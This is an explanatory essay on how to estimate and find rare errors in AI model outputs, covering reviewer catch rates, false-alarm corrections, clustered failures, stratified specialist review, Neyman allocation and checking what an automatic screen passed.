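*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a study reports no side effects, medical researchers should ask how many patients the investigators followed and for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

The catch rate, *s*, accounts for the reviewer's thoroughness. A check finds an error only if the output contains one (probability *p*) and the reviewer notices it (probability *s*), so *ps* replaces *p* in the formula. The number of checks required becomes ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *ps*), and the upper limit on *p* after *n* clean checks becomes about 3/(*ns*).

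| Catch rate | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs | Upper limit on the error rate after 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5,990 | 0.2% |
| 5% | about 59,900 | 2% |
| 0.1% | about 3 million | almost 100% |

Vets have long used this calculation to decide how many animals to test before declaring a herd free of a disease, and Ausvet offers an online calculator for it.

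A catch rate of 5% is plausible, even for people whose job is to judge harm. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event, and their estimated catch rates ranged from 5.6% to 93.1%. If one output in a thousand contains an error, a reviewer with the highest catch rate would need about 3,200 checks, and one with the lowest would need about 53,500.

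The number of checks needed rises as the catch rate falls, so a specialist who charges more per check can still cost less overall. A specialist who catches 60% of a certain kind of error finds as many in one check, on average, as a generalist who catches 5% finds in twelve. The specialist therefore costs less per error found if they charge less than twelve times the generalist's price per check.

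The catch rate in the formula must be the rate for the kind of error being estimated. Suppose generalists catch half of a model's ordinary mistakes but only one in a thousand of its specialist-only errors. If they check 3,000 outputs and find nothing, ordinary mistakes probably affect no more than 0.2% of outputs, but specialist-only errors could still affect almost any share of them, as the last row of the table shows.

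*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations. The rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 3%, but a human who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Part of the reason was that the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores that an AI judge gave for quality. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, and the check passed them all. Its catch rate for defects of this kind was zero, so a larger sample would not have helped.

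### When most flags are false alarms

The calculations so far assume that every flag is a real error. When errors are rare, even a careful reviewer's flags are mostly false alarms. For example, suppose one in 1,000 outputs contains an error, and a reviewer catches 50% of errors but also flags 5% of correct outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the reviewer flags 5 of the 10 errors and about 500 correct outputs, so only about 1% of the flags are real errors.

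The rarer the error, the fewer false alarms it takes to produce this result. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, consider a medical condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test catches every case but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of its positive results are real.

The standard correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, converts a flagged share into an error rate: (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a study of pregnant people in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. An earlier study had put the test's catch rate at 94.1% and its false alarm rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these rates lowers the estimated share of people with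 HIV to 2.4%.

The corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to zero or almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because the earlier study tested only 32 people without HIV, and one of them tested positive.

An auditor looking for rare errors would have the same problem. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the flagged share is 5.045%. With the correct false alarm rate of 5%, the correction gives the true error rate of 0.1%. If the auditor assumes a false alarm rate of 4.9% instead, the estimate triples to 0.32%, and at 5.1% it is negative. To measure a 5% false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would need about 180,000 outputs already known to be correct.

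Negative estimates do occur. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether the titles that models recommended existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples for estimating one of the judge's two rates, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero. They kept the uncorrected figures as their main result. Other researchers replace a negative estimate with zero, as Kim and colleagues did when they measured how much reviewers overlap. A zero produced this way means only that false alarms could account for all the flags, and is not evidence that errors are absent.

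The correction also fails when the catch rate and the false alarm rate are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate then becomes unstable and its margin of error can grow sharply. For the crowd raters in SummEval, the two rates for relevance were 17% and 14%. The correction divides by the difference between them, three percentage points, so a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by 33 points.

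Both rates may also be wrong for the outputs under review if those outputs are harder than the ones used to measure the rates. *From Alarms to Probabilities* reports a project in which people listened to machine recordings for signs of a fault. In a blind test on the hardest recordings, the false alarm rate was 58%. The researchers assumed a rate of 5–10% for recordings with clear sounds and corrected each group separately.

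Vets avoid much of this trouble by following up every positive result until they confirm it or show that it was false. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes this practice for infections that are rare or absent. Investigators can then treat the false alarm rate as zero, and the simple formula applies again. A developer could likewise send every flag to a specialist. With a catch rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the 5,990 checks in the table would produce about 300 flags, of which about three would be real errors. Follow-up would not find errors that the first reviewer missed.

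Without a follow-up, it takes many checks to show that errors are rare, even when there are none. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test for a tapeworm infection with a 2% false alarm rate. Suppose health officials want 99% confidence that less than 1% of a region's population is infected. If nobody there is infected, 500 tests give them only a 33% chance of reaching that confidence. With 7,500 tests, the chance is 99.9%.

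### Errors that arrive together

One error in what an AI model has learned can cause many wrong answers. A model that has wrongly learned that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid fat will probably give the same bad advice about breakfast, snacks and recovery from surgery. If a reviewer checks ten answers about diet and pancreatic cancer and finds them all correct, the last nine provide little evidence beyond the first.

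Statisticians allow for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of outputs in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outputs in the same group. The correlation is 0 if an error in one answer says nothing about the others, and 1 if the answers in a group are always all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the number of independent checks they are worth.

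Kaur works through an example with groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so 2,995 checks provide about as much information as 1,576 independent ones, and the auditor needs about 5,700 checks instead. With groups of 25, the design effect is 3.4 and the auditor needs about 10,200. These figures are rough, and for a formal limit Kaur recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

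The design effect matters when the sample contains groups, such as 25 versions of each test question. It doesn't apply when the auditor draws single outputs at random from a large frame, because each draw has the same chance of hitting an error regardless of earlier draws. Suppose a model gets every question wrong on one topic in 1,000. An auditor who checks ten answers on each of 30 random topics has a 3% chance of finding the problem. Checking one answer on each of 300 random topics takes the same number of checks and raises the chance to 26%.

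Some evidence suggests that model failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small models on many versions of the same school maths problems and found that failures followed systematic patterns instead of being spread evenly.

Clustering can also spoil attempts to estimate a rare failure rate with fewer checks. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests a method that makes a model's failures more frequent, labels about a thousand runs and then calculates how often the unaltered model would fail. On some programming tasks, the altered runs contained few of the specific failures that the unaltered model produces, and some estimates were far too low. Others were far too high because a single rare failure appeared once and dominated the calculation.

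### Seventeen audits a quarter

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same formula to plan a different kind of check. AI writes most of the new code at leading AI companies, and staff may approve work they don't understand. In the proposed audits, independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on it.

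The table shows how many audits it takes to find at least one failure.

| Share of audits that would end in failure | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a modest quarterly budget. Seventeen are enough because they are looking for a widespread loss of understanding, and a single failure would lead to closer scrutiny. If only 1% of audits would end in failure, auditors would need 459 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues say that at lower failure rates auditors have to look for warning signs and use them to choose what to audit.

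The stated assumptions are that auditors choose the work at random and that failures are independent. Failures may not be independent, since a team that doesn't understand one of its projects may not understand the next. If the 17 audits came in groups of about four per team, with a correlation of 0.5 within teams, the design effect would be 2.5. The audits would then be equivalent to about seven independent ones, and the chance of finding a failure would fall from 99% to roughly 86%. Spreading the audits over more teams would make this drop smaller.

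The failure rate in the table also includes only the gaps in understanding that auditors notice. If staff don't understand 25% of the work but auditors notice only 60% of these cases, the relevant rate is 15%, and a 99% chance of finding at least one takes 29 audits.

### Failures that appear only on some runs

A model can give different answers to the same question, so an error rate of one in 1,000 can arise in two ways. The model may always fail on one question in 1,000 and never on the rest, as it might if it had learned one fact wrong. Or it may fail on each question once in 1,000 runs, as it might if it occasionally made a random slip.

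Suppose a model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. It might always fail on one question in 1,000, or it might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time it answers any question. Asking each of 1,000 questions five times would produce about five failures in both cases. In the first case, the failures would all be answers to the same question, and four of the five runs of each question would add no information about the overall error rate. In the second, they would probably be answers to five different questions, and repeating a question would be as useful as asking a new one. An auditor who wants the overall error rate and doesn't know which case applies should therefore ask as many different questions as possible, once each. Repeated runs help identify which questions the model answers unreliably.

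A report that mixes prompts and responses is hard to interpret. Kaur's example is Anthropic's published description of its Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported a harmful response to four of the prompts, a rate of about 1.2% per prompt (margin of error 0.33% to 3.09%). Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters to them, but it can't be calculated because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

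In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) measured how much a few runs can miss. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety test, and had an AI judge mark unsafe responses. They ran every prompt five times, then another 150 times in a separate test.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, 5 runs | 7.50% | 0.63% |
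| Unsafe responses, 150 runs | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response, 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

The overall rate hardly changed, but the number of prompts known to cause failures doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. The formula predicts this for failures that appear only on some runs. A prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of producing no failures in five runs.

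Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater looked for a way to choose which ones to rerun. They trained a model to predict failures from a prompt's wording and meaning, using only the results of the first five runs, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top 10% of the ranking contained 25.4% of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice. A simpler ranking, by similarity to prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well, and an auditor could use it without training a model.

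Even so, about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four-fifths of Gemma's were outside the top 10%, so a low rank is weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Some of the hidden failures may be false alarms. One flag in 150 runs was enough to count a prompt as failing, and one author who rated 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels disagreed with about a fifth of the judge's flags.

The failures in this study were unsafe answers, which an AI judge can often recognise. It caught 76% of them, according to the author's ratings. For specialist-only errors the catch rate could be close to zero, which would leave almost no failures to base the ranking on. A specialist would have to find the first few errors before an auditor could use them to decide which questions to run again.

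## Dividing specialist time between fields

Few developers can pay specialists to read more than a small share of a model's output, so someone has to decide how many answers specialists will read from each field. A random sample of all the output works badly for small fields. If one answer in a hundred concerns drug doses for children with cancer, a sample of 300 will contain about three, too few to judge the model's dosing advice reliably. A stratified audit avoids this by drawing a separate random sample from each field.

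### How a stratified audit works

The auditor lists the outputs, say 100,000 answers from the past month, and sorts them by the expertise needed to check them, which can differ from the subject of the question. For example, a parent might ask about a holiday with a child who is having chemotherapy. Most of the answer will be travel advice, but if it recommends a yellow fever vaccination, a paediatric oncologist should read it, because the vaccine contains a live virus that can be dangerous to a child with a weakened immune system.

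In this example, 90,000 answers go into a general stratum, 9,000 into clinical pharmacology and 1,000 into paediatric oncology dosing. The auditor decides how many reviews each stratum will get, draws that many answers from it at random, and sends each to a reviewer who works in that field. Specialists shouldn't choose the answers themselves, because they would probably pick the ones that look interesting, and nobody would know how those compare with the rest.

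Finally, the auditor weights the results back together:

overall error rate = the sum, over all strata, of *W* × (errors found ÷ reviews),

where *W* is the stratum's share of the outputs. Suppose reviewers find 1 error in 106 general answers, 5 in 131 pharmacology answers and 8 in 79 dosing answers. That makes 14 errors in 316 answers, or 4.4%, but a quarter of the sample came from a field that produces 1% of the output. The weighted estimate is 0.9 × 0.94% + 0.09 × 3.8% + 0.01 × 10.1%, or about 1.3%.

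### Answers in the wrong stratum

Weighting can't correct for answers sorted into the wrong stratum. In the sample above, each general answer represents 849 outputs and each dosing answer about 13. If the sorting software puts a dosing answer in the general stratum, the auditor will probably never draw it, and if they do, a generalist will probably miss any specialist error in it.

The generalist may instead recognise that the answer is outside their field and send it to an oncologist, who finds an error. The answer still has to count for 849 outputs, because it was sampled at the rate for general answers. This one error would raise the estimated error rate from 1.3% to about 2.1%. Moving the answer to the dosing stratum would make the estimate too low on average.

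Reviewers should therefore be free to abstain, as the physicians in the German study were, and the auditor should put doubtful answers in the more specialised stratum. Some specialists will then spend time on answers that anyone could have checked, but a dosing error that no specialist sees would be worse. Neither precaution helps if a field is missing from the list.

### Failing groups inside a field

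A stratum can have a tolerable error rate and still contain a small group of outputs that are nearly all wrong. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They studied a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

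A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that the model had missed and noticed that many of these patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, apparently because it had learned to rely on the drain. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the average looked good even though the model did worse on untreated patients, the ones whose lives are at risk.

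Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Specialists can list subgroups in advance and label them in the test data, but this works only for the subgroups they think of. Using this method, they found that a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures caught 90.0% of the subtle ones. Specialists can also look for a pattern in the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one. The third way is to have software cluster the outputs by the model's internal representations. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 84% of those in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many. Clustering separated the known subgroups poorly on X-rays of limbs.

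More recent work has not removed these limits. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have recorded about each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that clustering can miss a failing group, because training leads a network to discard details that seem irrelevant to its task, and these may include the ones that set the group apart. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to identify relevant subsets and test each one separately, which again requires someone to have recorded what defines them.

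Suppose 5% of a model's dosing answers concern infants, and the model gets all of those wrong. A sample of 13 dosing answers has a 51% chance of including none about infants. A sample of 79 will include about four, which will make up roughly half of the errors found. An oncologist who writes down the cause of each error is likely to notice the pattern, but an auditor who records only "right" or "wrong" will see only a 10% error rate. If the oncologist does notice it, the auditor should draw a fresh sample of answers about infants to check, since four errors can share a feature by chance.

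### How many reviews each field gets

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described how to divide a sample between strata so that the estimate of the overall average is as precise as possible. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a version for strata in which checks cost different amounts. For errors, it makes the number of reviews in each stratum proportional to

*W* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ √*c*,

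where *p* is the stratum's error rate and *c* is the cost of one review.

The rule minimizes the variance of the overall estimate for a given budget. A stratum with *n* reviews adds *W*²*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* to that variance. One more review costs *c* and lowers the variance by about *W*²*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*². If a dollar reduced the variance more in one stratum than in another, the auditor could improve the estimate by moving money there. At the best allocation, *W*²*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*cn*²) is therefore the same in every stratum, and solving for *n* gives the rule.

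This example divides a $30,000 budget among the three fields above. For general answers, with a 1% error rate and $10 reviews, the expression is 0.9 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ÷ √10, or 0.0283. It is 0.00176 for pharmacology and 0.00021 for dosing. Multiplying each value by about 59,800 gives the number of reviews in each field that uses the full budget.

| Field | Share of outputs | Error rate | Cost of a review | Reviews to estimate the overall error rate | Harm per error | Reviews to estimate total harm |
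|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% | 1% | $10 | 1,690 | 1 | 106 |
| Clinical pharmacology | 9% | 4% | $100 | 105 | 20 | 131 |
| Paediatric oncology dosing | 1% | 10% | $200 | 13 | 100 | 79 |

If every error counts the same, dosing gets only 13 reviews, even though the model is wrong there ten times as often as in general answers. The field is so small that even a large mistake about its error rate hardly changes the average. The allocation also uses the square roots of the error rate and the price, so a tenfold higher error rate only triples the number of reviews, and a twentyfold higher price divides it by about 4.5.

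In the last column, the rule multiplies each stratum's share by the harm of an error. Dosing then gets about $15,800, more than half the budget.

The Neyman rule estimates the overall rate only slightly more precisely here than proportional allocation, which divides reviews among fields by their share of the output. Proportional allocation would assign the fields 1,350, 135 and 15 reviews. Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.29 under the Neyman rule. An auditor who needs only the overall rate could therefore use proportional allocation.

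### Measuring errors, finding them and preventing harm

The allocation depends far more on the aim than on the formula. The next table compares four ways to spend $30,000, assuming reviewers catch every error. "Harm found" is the sum of the harm weights of the errors in the sample.

| Allocation | Reviews (general, pharmacology, dosing) | Standard error of the overall error rate | Errors found, on average | Harm found, on average |
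|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the overall error rate | 1,690, 105, 13 | 0.29 points | 22 | 230 |
| For total harm | 106, 131, 79 | 0.89 points | 14 | 900 |
| Everything on general answers | 3,000, 0, 0 | no estimate | 30 | 30 |
| Everything on dosing | 0, 0, 150 | no estimate | 15 | 1,500 |

An auditor who wants to find as many errors as possible should look where each error costs the least to find, even though errors are more common elsewhere. A general error costs an average of $1,000 in reviewing to find, a dosing error $2,000 and a pharmacology error $2,500. But many of the 30 general errors may repeat the same few mistakes, so a developer who wants to discover new kinds of error should move money to another field once reviewers start seeing the same kinds again.

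The auditor would find the most harm by spending all the specialist time on dosing, but that would leave the other 99% of the output unexamined. The harm-weighted Neyman allocation is a compromise that covers every field and estimates total harm about twice as precisely as the allocation for the overall error rate. Patients have already received the sampled answers, so these reviews can prevent harm only if the developer can correct the cause of an error.

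Tax authorities face the same conflict between measuring errors and finding them. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of audit that the US Internal Revenue Service runs separately. The agency audits a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also audits returns that look suspicious, but leaves those audits out of the estimate.

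Henderson and colleagues used past audits to test whether one programme could both find underpaid tax and estimate total underreporting. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted underpayment badly biased the estimate. Adding even a few random picks greatly reduced the bias. Giving every return a known chance of selection and weighting the results accordingly could remove the bias, but it made the estimate less precise.

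A developer could also keep a random audit for measurement and use the remaining specialist time for targeted searches. The Internal Revenue Service uses its random audits to identify new areas of non-compliance as well as for measurement. Random reviews of AI output have the same advantage over targeted searches, which cover only areas where someone already expects errors.

### Who sets the harm weights

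The weights of 1, 20 and 100 are value judgments and can't be derived from review data. An oncologist can say what a tenfold overdose does to a child, but has no special authority to compare that with a hundred people getting bad tax advice. The developer has a commercial interest in low weights for the fields where its model does worst. A reasonable approach is for specialists to describe the consequences of typical errors in their field, and for people outside the product team, including some who represent patients or other users, to set the weights before anyone sees the results.

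Specialists have to take part because similar error rates can cause very different amounts of harm. In the X-ray study, one model had similarly low AUCs for degenerative joint disease (0.76) and collapsed lungs without a drain (0.77). Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the joint disease result unlikely to matter clinically, because the condition is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. They called the lung result far more concerning.

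An audit can go ahead even if people disagree about the weights. If one group wanted a dosing error to count 50 times as much as a general one and another wanted 200 times, the rule would give dosing 54 or 104 reviews, so a fourfold difference in weight would about double the number of dosing reviews. The estimated total harm is more sensitive to the weights and would roughly double. Publishing each field's error rate alongside the weighted total lets readers apply their own weights.

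A single weight per field also ignores how much harm varies between errors in the same field. A wrong dose may be off by 2% or by a factor of ten, and an error in a reply to a doctor who will check it is less dangerous than the same error in a reply to a parent. Specialists could instead score the harm of each error they find. The rule would then replace √(*p*(1 − *p*)) with the standard deviation of those scores, counting correct answers as zero.

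### When nobody knows the error rates

The Neyman rule requires the error rates that the audit is supposed to measure, so auditors usually start with a pilot, a small first sample from every stratum, and use its results to allocate the remaining reviews. When errors are rare, the pilot will often contain none. If 10% of dosing answers are wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors 35% of the time. If 1% of general answers are wrong, a sample of ten will contain none 90% of the time. An auditor who then put *p* = 0 into the formula would give that field no further reviews.

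A pilot can also find zero errors because it used the wrong reviewers. If generalists check the first dosing answers and miss every error, the rule will shift specialist time away from dosing, the field that needs it most.

Morikawa and colleagues simulated five strata with error rates from 2% to 35%. Allocating the sample from a small pilot made the mean squared error (the average squared gap between estimate and truth) 4 to 38 times as large as under the ideal allocation. Giving every stratum the same number of checks made it only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. *When and How to Pilot* (2026), which studies experiments with two treatment groups, attributes the loss to relying on a small, noisy estimate. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, found that in such experiments a Neyman allocation from a small pilot can do worse than an even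 split, particularly when outcomes vary by about the same amount in both groups.

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) use a pilot that checks ten outputs per stratum. To make the pilot less misleading, they add half an error and half a correct answer to each stratum's count, so a stratum with no observed errors gets an estimated error rate of 4.5% instead of zero. They also keep the pilot separate in the final calculation, because simply pooling it with later checks can bias the estimate when the pilot results determine the number of later checks.

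Morikawa and colleagues' own method updates the allocation after every check. For each stratum, it randomly draws a level of variation that is plausible given the results so far, then assigns the next check to the stratum where it would help most. A stratum with few checks has a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps returning to it. In the simulation, its mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. But the method needs each result before it can choose the next output, while specialists usually work in batches.

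Even the best allocation for estimating the average error rate can leave a small field with too few reviews, so Morikawa and colleagues recommend a minimum number of checks per stratum. To set the minimum, an auditor can choose an error rate that would be alarming in that field and calculate how many reviews would probably reveal it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a 10% error rate requires 29 reviews and a 5% rate requires 59. With only 13 dosing reviews, the specialists have a 25% chance of finding nothing if the error rate is 10%, and after a clean result the true rate could still be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence.

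Raising the dosing reviews from 13 to 29 costs $3,200. If the auditor takes the money from the other two fields, the standard error of the overall rate rises only from 0.29 to 0.30 percentage points. But showing that dosing errors are rare, with a rate below 1%, would take 299 reviews and cost $59,800, twice the budget. If the auditor spent the entire $30,000 on dosing and the specialists found no errors in 150 answers, the error rate could still be about 2%.

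### Tests of the allocation rules

Several groups have tested allocation rules on datasets with known correct answers, which they hid and then revealed only for the items sampled under each rule. Most of these groups formed strata from an automatic prediction of whether the model was right, not from fields of knowledge.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) compared ways of dividing a sample among ten strata to evaluate image classifiers. Proportional allocation was at least as precise as simple random sampling in every comparison, and on some tasks its mean squared error was about one-tenth as large. Neyman allocation was sometimes more precise still, but it could do worse than simple random sampling when it was based on unadjusted predictions. Fogliato and colleagues therefore recommend proportional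 allocation as the default.

Stratifying by field won't give the tenfold gain when errors are rare. It helps most when nearly all outputs in one stratum are right and nearly all in another are wrong. In the $30,000 example, the error rates range only from 1% to 10%, so 1,500 answers drawn without strata would give almost the same standard error as proportional allocation. The reason to stratify here is to get a separate result for each field.

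Choi and colleagues tested allocation on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered with 80.5% accuracy. They grouped the questions into strata by the model's stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times. With 200 checks, the typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.56 percentage points when every stratum got an equal number, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with a Neyman allocation based on the true error rates. Simple random sampling would have given about 2.8, so equal allocation was less accurate than not stratifying. The model was highly confident most of the time, so an equal split put most of the checks in small strata.

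Choi and colleagues also show that proportional allocation gives the strongest limit on the chance of a large estimation error that holds whatever the error rates are. This may appeal to an auditor who doesn't trust any prior estimate of those rates, but the limit is very loose. It requires about 740 checks for 95% confidence of being within five percentage points of the true rate, and about 74,000 for half a percentage point, so it has little practical value when the error rate is near 1%.

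*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compares 13 methods of choosing which outputs to check, both to estimate accuracy and to find failures. The methods were tested on 17 models that classify computer code. The table gives typical results for five models that look for security flaws. Every method except simple random sampling used the same risk score, which is higher when the model is less certain between possible answers.

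| Method, with 200 checks | Typical error of the accuracy estimate | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 3.4 points | 77 |
| KCenterHT (strata that cover the whole range of risk scores) | 2.8 points | 76 |
| DeepEST (adaptive search guided by risk scores) | 8.7 points | 95 |

The method with the best accuracy estimate found no more failures than random sampling. DeepEST found about a quarter more, but its accuracy estimate was far worse, even though the researchers corrected for unequal chances of selection. The general pattern was the same across the three tasks. This supports setting aside separate specialist time for measuring accuracy and for finding failures. However, random sampling found a failure in more than a third of its checks, so the study can't show how large the difference would be for rare errors.

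### Why confidence misleads

A model's confidence is easy to collect, but it is a risky guide to where specialists should look. If confidence is used to estimate error rates, the Neyman rule assigns very few reviews to a stratum in which the model is nearly certain, because that stratum appears to have almost no errors. If the model is wrong there, the specialists are unlikely to discover it.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows this happening in a study of 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. The study used an automatic score for how likely the evidence was to support each answer. For one system, the scores in the top stratum were close to certainty, but human raters had found the evidence inadequate for 23% of the answers. The rule cut that stratum from 25 checks to 5, and the mean squared error of the overall estimate rose by 72%.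 For another system, the same rule halved the error because it moved checks away from strata in which the human verdicts were all the same. An auditor can't tell which case applies without checking some of the answers with near-certain scores.

Exaggerated confidence makes the problem worse. When Liu and colleagues made the scores more extreme, the estimates got worse in 26 of 27 tests. Models often overstate their confidence. Choi and colleagues tested eight models on questions with images and found that all were overconfident on average, one by almost 60 percentage points.

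Stratifying by confidence also worked poorly for the code models. Asgari and colleagues tested a method that forms strata and divides the checks among them by Neyman allocation. With strata based on confidence, the method estimated accuracy less well than simple random sampling in all three tasks. It did better than random sampling when the strata were based on how unusual each piece of code was compared with the training examples.

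Models probably state high confidence when they make errors that only specialists can detect. A model that tells people with pancreatic cancer to avoid fat is repeating advice found in many texts about healthy eating, so its stated confidence is likely to be high. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in its dosing answers, but 10% of them are wrong. Using the implied error rate of 1% in the Neyman rule, instead of the true 10%, would cut the dosing reviews from 13 to about 4, and four reviews would have a 66% chance of finding no errors.

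## Checking what the first review passed

In a two-stage review, an inexpensive first reviewer, such as an AI judge or a team of crowd raters, reads every answer, and specialists read only the ones it flags. The specialists therefore never see the errors that the first reviewer misses, which are likely to include most of the errors that only specialists can detect.

Suppose a model has given 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 contain an error that only a specialist can detect. The screen flags 2,000 answers, and 100 of those contain such an error. The other 900 are among the 98,000 answers that the screen passed. Specialists have time to read 300 answers, and they catch every error in them.

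If specialists read only flagged answers, they find about 15 errors and learn that about 5% of the flagged answers contain one. They learn nothing about the 900 errors the screen missed, because their results would be the same if it had missed none or 9,000.

If specialists read 150 flagged answers and a random 150 of the passed ones, they find about nine errors, seven or eight among the flagged answers and one or two among the passed. That is about six fewer than they would find by reading 300 flagged answers, but the random sample lets them estimate how many errors the screen missed. Each error in that sample represents about 653 passed answers (98,000 ÷ 150).

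| Errors found in 150 passed answers | Chance of this result | Estimated errors missed by the screen | Upper limit, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 1,940 |
| 1 | 35% | 653 | 3,060 |
| 2 | 24% | 1,307 | 4,050 |

The estimate is poor, and the specialists would have to read nearly 11,000 passed answers to get within about 20% of the true number. Still, even a sample with no errors would show that the screen probably missed no more than about 2,000. If the specialists do find one or two errors, they can explain them, and the developer can then search the remaining passed answers for the same mistakes.

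A developer who only wants to count errors would do better to ignore this screen. A random sample of 300 from all 100,000 answers would contain about three errors and give an estimated total with a standard error of about 570, compared with about 760 for the half-and-half split. Reviewing flagged answers finds more errors to fix but makes the count less precise.

### The documents that lawyers discard

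Lawyers have faced this problem for decades. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over its relevant emails and files, often from a collection too large to read. Technology-assisted review (TAR) software or a keyword search picks out the documents that look relevant, and lawyers read those. To check the rest, they use an elusion test. *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, a professional body for electronic evidence specialists, defines it as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to read or hand over. Relativity's software guide, *Review validation statistics*, calls the share of relevant documents among the discards the "error rate of the discard pile".

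People who search large collections tend to overestimate how much they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched the documents from a train accident until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack think people often mistake a high share of relevant results for a complete search. An AI developer whose screen is usually right when it flags an error could likewise wrongly assume that it catches most errors.

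A low elusion rate can be just as misleading. In the example above, only 0.9% of the passed answers contain a specialist-only error, yet the screen missed 90% of all specialist-only errors. To judge the screen, the auditor needs to compare the number of errors it missed with the number it found.

The number found also needs checking, and ACEDS warns that an elusion sample alone can make a review look more complete than it is. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend sampling 400 of the documents that the lawyers plan to hand over, 400 that the lawyers read and rejected, and 1,600 that the software excluded. In an AI audit, the second sample would consist of flagged answers that a first reviewer dismissed as false alarms. A generalist who sorts the flags before specialists see them could easily dismiss a correct flag.

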